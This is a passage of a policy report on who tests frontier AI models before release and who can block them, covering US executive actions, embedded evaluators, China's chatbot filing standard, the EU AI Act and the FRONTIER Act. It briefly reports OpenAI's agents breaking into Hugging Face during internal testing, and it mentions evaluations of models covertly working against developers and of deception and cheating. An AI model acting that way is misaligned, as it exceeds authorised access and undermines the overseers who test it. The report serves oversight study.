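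The 30 days end when the partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. If a developer planned to give its model to partners on May 1 and to everyone on June 1, the government could have it from April 1.

The only consequence of crossing this threshold is that the government would like early access to the model, so a model that crosses it hasn't failed a test in the usual sense. The threshold also covers only hacking, which means that a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below it.

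The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, as a veto against Claude Fable 5 ten days later.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's essay *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The order is clearer about the director's power to set the standard than about the power to rule on individual models, but it names nobody else to make those rulings.

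Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the government to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order contains none.

The research centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department. They would probably be good at catching an honest error in the benchmark, but less likely to resist a senior official who wanted a particular answer.

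The agencies finished the framework for this testing by its August 1 deadline, according to a White House official (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

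It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them, while a small one that hasn't may not know whether they apply to its model.

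### How a voluntary request can bind

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

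OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that The Information obtained that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had just taken Fable 5 offline. A developer in that position compares the cost of waiting with the risk of refusing. Let D be the number of days it would have to wait, S the length of a suspension if the government imposed one, q the chance of that happening, and m how many times more a day of suspension costs than a day of waiting. Ignoring everything else, it pays to wait when:

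q × S × m > D

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If the wait is 14 days and each day of waiting loses the developer as much money as a day of suspension, a developer should agree to the wait only if it thinks refusal carries more than a 74% chance of suspension. But a suspension interrupts customers who already rely on the model, and some of them will switch to a rival. If that makes each day of suspension three times as costly, a 25% chance is enough. The government can therefore get developers to agree without issuing another directive, as long as they think it might issue one.

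In July the administration appeared to extend its influence from one model to the lists of organisations that get early access. Anthropic had chosen the partners for its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that both lists would need explicit government approval. The executive order had described choosing partners as a collaboration. If the government must approve the lists, it can in effect veto any release to those partners.

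A White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". If the official meant public releases, both the denial and the report can be accurate, because the report concerned early access. Calling the system voluntary also settles little, because OpenAI's participation in June was voluntary too. But the claim about partner lists depends on anonymous sources, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that confirms it.

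David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, warned that other countries would not follow American rules. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. His warning is a good argument against long delays for capabilities that anyone can soon download, but a weaker one against a two-week test of a model well ahead of the rest.

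### Britain's access, and who controls it

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published before taking its current name in 2025, describes what a government tester needs from developers. The tester needs a version of the model that answers any request, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. It also needs regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators and a guarantee that the company won't record the tests.

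The institute designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before it receives a model. This makes it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. It then works in tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- If they reveal something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks on manual testing and new ways of attacking the model.
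- The most serious cases go to outside experts and sometimes to trials with human participants, which can take several weeks.

A short testing window limits which dangers the institute can find. With less than a week, as it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could run the automated tests but would struggle to complete the others. A developer can therefore make the deeper tests impossible by setting an early release date, even if it never forbids them.

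The institute considered the science too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. It wanted to eventually define in advance which results would cross each danger threshold. Until then, it would report its findings to the developer before release, and the developer would decide what to do about them.

Another government can also interfere with the institute's access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had reversed that decision by October 2026. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, so the request either came later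 or didn't stop every test. If the report is right, the institute needs permission from both the developer and the US government to test an American model before release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers, because a model can cause harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face in July during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this because it was preparing to do that work, but a veto over release can't prevent harm that happens before anyone requests a release.

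Evaluators' rights to publish have grown along with their access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its earlier contracts, under which assessors needed written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviewed their reports for accuracy and confidentiality and never made payment depend on the results.

Anthropic had a similar power over METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they did not change their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. But they had agreed to the terms before they knew how Anthropic would use them, and an evaluator who fears a veto may soften a report before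 submitting it.

On October 15, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings but can't veto METR's conclusions.

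METR soon used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) considers whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

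That is good evidence that METR can contradict a company that gives it access. However, the company still controls the threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not reclassify the models, and its review appeared almost four months after the date it concerned.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four evaluators on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of their terms.

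| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
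| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's limit could matter a lot in practice. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a safety monitor for a week. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule does prevent Apollo from publishing rumors as fact.

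OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. With that explanation, readers will at least know that some evidence is missing.

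Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment for the six-week pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee.

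Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not yet on an approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

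The criticism is fair, because outsiders learn which questions to ask through chance conversations. A harder problem is that even an assessor who can read every message in the company may lack a reliable test for whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers who find security flaws routinely allow this, since early publication would help attackers. But if OpenAI had 60 days to fix a fault and planned to release the model in 30, the public could be using the model for a month before learning about the fault.

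### The White House Accord

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. The company first monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

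The auditor judges whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a company's control is to hold back any model that answers more than 10% of a set of dangerous biology questions. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test correctly and obeyed the limit, without deciding whether 5% would have been a better limit.

The companies added deadlines in December, as Stan reports. By December 31, each must form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the first compliance meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet every date and release several models before its first audit is finished.

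Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. Until then, a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's anger, but no penalty under the Accord.

### Has outside testing changed a release?

The clearest reported delay is to GPT-5.6. Officials asked for a staged release because of the abilities they had seen in a preview of the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol under July 9, which roughly fits Altman's hope of a wider release within weeks.

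There is moderately strong evidence that the government changed this release, since Altman's memo reads as though he was accepting terms he disliked. The evidence that testing caused the change is weaker. Nobody has published results showing that GPT-5.6 failed a test, and the request came soon after the Fable 5 directive, when officials might have been cautious about any powerful model. However, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before that directive.

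Government pressure may also have slowed an earlier Mythos model. The Next Web reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan in spring 2026 to expand access beyond its first partners. By June more than 150 organisations had the model, so the White House either dropped its opposition or failed to stop the expansion. The episode looks more like a policy dispute than the result of a test.

The effects of private evaluators are better documented, but they have been on tests and reports rather than releases. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its attempts to train dangerous abilities into them. OpenAI changed its method in response and recorded which recommendations it had rejected and why. According to the same post, outside assessments have also shaped deployment decisions, but the post names no release that OpenAI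 delayed or cancelled because of one.

In a similar case, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. This suggests that METR had real influence over Anthropic's public reporting, though not over which models it sold. METR designed its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a regular check on whole companies, independent of their release dates and not meant to affect any particular launch.

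By comparison, OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra by several weeks because of its own tests and judgment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions.

Public cases may be a poor guide to how often outside testing works, because the agreements would hide some of its biggest successes. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms keep results from an unreleased model confidential unless the company agrees to their publication. If an assessor found a fault so serious that OpenAI abandoned the model, the results could stay secret. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would have the same effect. Outsiders can't tell whether such cases exist, so developers shouldn't get credit for them.

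## Where the law makes release depend on tests

Some laws give outsiders more power over releases than the voluntary agreements do. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot offline until it is satisfied with the chatbot's answers, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to have a model withdrawn. A bill in the US Congress would let the commerce secretary suspend a model. The laws differ most in what happens if no official acts. The service stays offline in China, while the model can go on sale in Europe and America.

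### How a Chinese chatbot gets online

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots and image generators open to the public. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

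1. The company completes an older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its own service and submits a report, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. It gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
4. If the CAC dislikes the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

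Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, although the lawyers contradicted one another on some points and said the procedure kept changing.

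No company formally fails, because it can always try again, and the government publishes only the successes. Completed filings rose from 190 in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). They reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That growth suggests most serious applicants eventually get through, but nobody outside can calculate a pass rate without a count of those still waiting.

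Another 955 apps had registered locally, the route for products that simply call a model whose filing is complete. The CAC's decision on one model can therefore determine whether many apps built on it can enter the market.

### The standard behind the filing

The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The company writes its own questions, subject to these minimums:

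| Test | Question bank | Sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Companies must update the questions at least once a month, have a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and reassess the service after an important update.

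In a hypothetical case, two companies test their chatbots:

| Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, according to human checkers | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 990 of 1,000 (99%) |
| Safe answers, according to software | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) | 985 of 1,000 (98.5%) |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 288 of 300 (96%) | 299 of 300 (99.7%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 12 of 300 (4%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
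| Outcome | Pass | Fail |

Chatbot B gives fewer unsafe answers but fails because it refuses too many acceptable questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The acceptable questions in the test must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None specifically covers hacking or building weapons, although officials could probably fit some of these dangers under national security or terrorism. China has the strictest requirements for release of the laws compared here, but it designed them mainly to control content.

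The pass rates are averages, so a chatbot can pass while failing completely on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about promoting terrorism, and the bank of 500 questions the model should refuse needs only 20. A chatbot that gave an unsafe answer to all 70 but was otherwise perfect would score 97.5% on the first bank and 96% on the second. Its scores on random samples would vary a little, but it would usually pass.

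CSET's translation lists 41 organisations as drafters. By my count, 23 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and the rest are universities, research institutes and government bodies. So some developers helped write the standard for their own chatbots and also write the test questions.

That gives them less power than they would have under a purely private standard, because officials can put their own questions to the model. A company that met every number in the standard could therefore still fail to satisfy the CAC. No official source explains what these questions are, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content to matter most. The 90% pass rate is in the body of the standard, while the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

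### What Europe requires before release

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the CAC's filing for general-purpose models, and developers don't need anyone's approval to release one. Developers of the most advanced models must still evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce any serious risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks they must address.

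The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria for acceptable risk and judge whether the model meets them.

Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where they can't find anyone qualified. They must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which they interpret as three levels:

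- At the lowest, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, with very little information about how it works. This might suit a minor update.
- The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial technical information, for a model that is much more capable than the last.
- At the highest, evaluators can examine the model's internals fully and train it further. This might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

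The EU has not adopted this proposal. Until someone settles the matter, a developer could offer the lowest level for a major release and argue that it was appropriate.

### What the AI Office can do afterwards

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also require a developer to take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

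Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release but does not have to, and that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

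The office also has to find out about problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as well as channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other developers' models.

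### The influence of Europe's standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard is optional, but a company that uses another method must show that it is good enough.

Suppose a standard required 200 jailbreak prompts and a 95% refusal rate. A developer that met it would be presumed to comply with the law. One that used 2,000 harder prompts and got 90% might have a safer model, but would have to persuade the AI Office of that. The drafters could not stop any particular release, but they would have chosen the test that most companies take, so it matters that industry members make up a large share of the drafting committee, JTC 21.

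For general-purpose models, developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard replaces it. The AI Act comes closer to a release gate for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, because providers must show that a system complies before they sell it. But in 2026 the EU passed a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which postponed those rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the drafters more time, but Europe's strictest checks before release will not be in force until then.

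### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

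As enacted, neither law sets a test that a model must pass or requires a licence to release one. But under SB 53, if a company's published framework promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test, releasing one anyway could break the law. The company writes that promise itself and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

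A federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. It would work as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses private Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods and must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
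2. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire one.
3. The IVO examines the developer's safeguards and reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. It recommends any fixes it considers necessary.
4. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
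5. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

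An IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no pass mark and doesn't specify how to compare the two. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of killing a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the model passes. A higher value for each life or a lower estimate of the benefits could reverse the result.

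Most bad findings would not reach the secretary for an emergency order. If an IVO found a serious weakness but no imminent catastrophe, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response, which the developer would have to pass on to the Under Secretary. The bill would fine a developer for failing to reply but sets no specific fine for rejecting the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary could require some fixes by regulation.

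The reporting schedule also isn't tied to releases. If an IVO reported on March 1 and the developer released a new model on March 2, the next regular report might not be due until September 1. The IVO would have to report within seven days if it decided that the new model had invalidated its earlier findings, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, but neither step would have to happen before the release.

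This is the main criticism in *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton wants a compulsory decision on whether each frontier model is safe before its public release, and points out that the bill never requires an IVO or the government to make one. The text supports this, since the only government requirement a large developer would have to meet before deploying a model is a current disclosure statement on file, which covers matters such as its ownership and address, and proof that it has paid a fee.

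The new office might also struggle to do its job. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in a one-sentence definition and sets no budget for it, yet gives the office 180 days to write the licensing rules.

### Would it have changed the Fable 5 case?

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would have to describe the circumstances behind the risk and the conditions for lifting the order. This requirement would have been a clear improvement on the June directive against Claude Fable 5, which gave Anthropic no details of the concern.

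A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary could replace it with a final order for 90 days, and renew that with a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but until one was issued they could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a suspension that long could end before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified it. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run it.

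The bill would make these orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That appears to rule out another improvised export control. But the limit applies only when the government acts for that reason, so officials who cited a vaguer threat to national security could argue that it didn't apply. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

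It is also unclear how the bill would treat Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same thing. Help with a cyber weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic because GPT-5.5 was on sale. But a separate exemption for publicly accessible information excludes information that comes from another foundation model. Congress would need to settle which provision applies.

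The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address some of the same subjects. Because the bill says "new", one could argue that existing state duties would survive.

### When nobody makes a decision

| Law | What can follow a failed test | If officials do nothing |
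|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | The company adjusts the service and the CAC tests it again | The service stays offline |
| EU AI Act | The developer must reduce serious risks, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the model | The model can go on sale |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer has duties to publish or report, but the state makes no release decision | The model can go on sale |
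| FRONTIER Act, if passed | The IVO recommends fixes, or reports an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours | The model can go on sale |

No failed test in the table automatically stops a release. Someone at the CAC has to judge the answers, and the Commission or the commerce secretary would have to issue an order. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 all leave the release decision to the developer.

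A backlog at China's CAC therefore delays harmless chatbots, whereas a backlog among the 36 evaluators at Europe's AI Office can leave a dangerous model on sale. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day.

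## What a developer is owed after a failed test

A model that fails a blocking test may be dangerous, or the test may be wrong. The developer can find out which only if the people who blocked the release explain what they found and let the developer check it. The developer needs, in order, notice of the block, the reasons for it, a chance to reproduce the result, a chance to fix the model and retake the test, and an appeal. Someone may also be able to override the result, and the block may expire.

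Take Calder again, the hypothetical company whose coding agent leaked passwords. Suppose the university's test has become a blocking test that allows leaks in at most three of 58 tasks, and Calder's next agent leaks in six.

### Notice, reasons and a second run

The notice should tell Calder which version of the agent failed, by how much, and which kinds of release must stop. If the notice is vague, a developer won't know what to fix. Anthropic had this problem in June. The directive behind what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban" gave no details of the security concern.

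The reasons should include, for each leak, the task, what the agent did and which rule the scorer applied. Calder could then spot a mistake like the earlier one, when the scorer counted passwords in a user's private log as leaks.

Calder should also be able to have the test rerun. Suppose the agent leaks in six tasks the first time and only two the second. If the difference is due to chance, eight leaks would split at least this unevenly between two runs about 27% of the time, so the second run doesn't show that the first was wrong. Together, the runs have eight leaks in 116 tasks, which is still above the limit, but Calder would pass if it could choose to count only the second run.

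The tasks are secret, so the university's staff would have to run the test while Calder's engineers watched. Even then, explaining six failures would reveal six tasks. After five such explanations, Calder might have seen 30 of the 58 tasks and could train its agent on them. Giving reasons would therefore be a lot of work for the university, because it would have to replace every task it disclosed.

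### The halt to CAISI's reports

Developers can train on a published test, and attackers can learn from one that covers pathogens. But a developer can't contest a question it never sees. The accurate model that failed because of 30 mistakes in the answer key would stay blocked if nobody outside the testing organization could read the key.

In June 2026, US officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story of June 9. The order came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally.

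The month before, the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The halt was only partial. On July 8 CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model. Later that month it and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. All the assessments of named models that NIST lists after the halt are of Chinese models.

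Even those became less informative. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had called for that research in its own AI plan.

Z.ai could read 21 pages from the Commerce Department about its model less than a month after the department sent Anthropic a letter with no details. The halt didn't cause this difference, since officials could have given Anthropic their reasons in private. A developer needs to know why its model failed, and the government can tell it confidentially. Public reports matter more to everyone else, including other developers who want to know whether the government treats them all alike.

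Executive Order 14409 doesn't guarantee developers even the private explanation. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, pointed out in a letter to the White House that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the classified assessments with developers. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

Outsiders have had little success getting the rules. The government released 132 pages of records in September after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

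### A European ruling on toy standards

European judges settled a similar dispute about chemistry sets. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of CEN, which wrote the standards and whose members sell them.

In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits in March 2024. The court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because following them brings a legal presumption of compliance. It held that the public's interest in knowing the law overrode the commercial interest in keeping the texts private. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

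The same reasoning should apply to harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act, so a developer could probably use the ruling to read the threshold it had to meet. It probably couldn't use the ruling to get secret test questions about dangerous subjects such as nerve agents. Under the EU's access law, the Commission weighs commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure, but it must refuse access to any document whose release would undermine public security.

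### Public rules and secret questions

A release gate can make the same division by publishing its rules and keeping the questions secret. NIST began a programme like this in July, a few weeks after the halt to CAISI's reports. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside experts supply a secret dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes each model's scores, the metric and the uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises a specification document for every task.

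The programme is voluntary and small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model. But it shows that a government laboratory can explain a score without revealing the data.

Evaluators can also be open about some aspects of tests on dangerous subjects. Britain's institute, UK AISI, says publicly that its shorter hacking tasks come in four levels of difficulty and that its longer ones use simulated networks. CAISSI is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its users, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

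A public specification describes what the test is supposed to measure, but it doesn't reveal errors in the answer key. Sample questions help a little. If 30 of 500 answers in the key are wrong and the evaluator releases 20 questions at random, there is a 28% chance that all 20 have correct answers. If the evaluator chooses the questions itself, it may release the 20 it checked most carefully.

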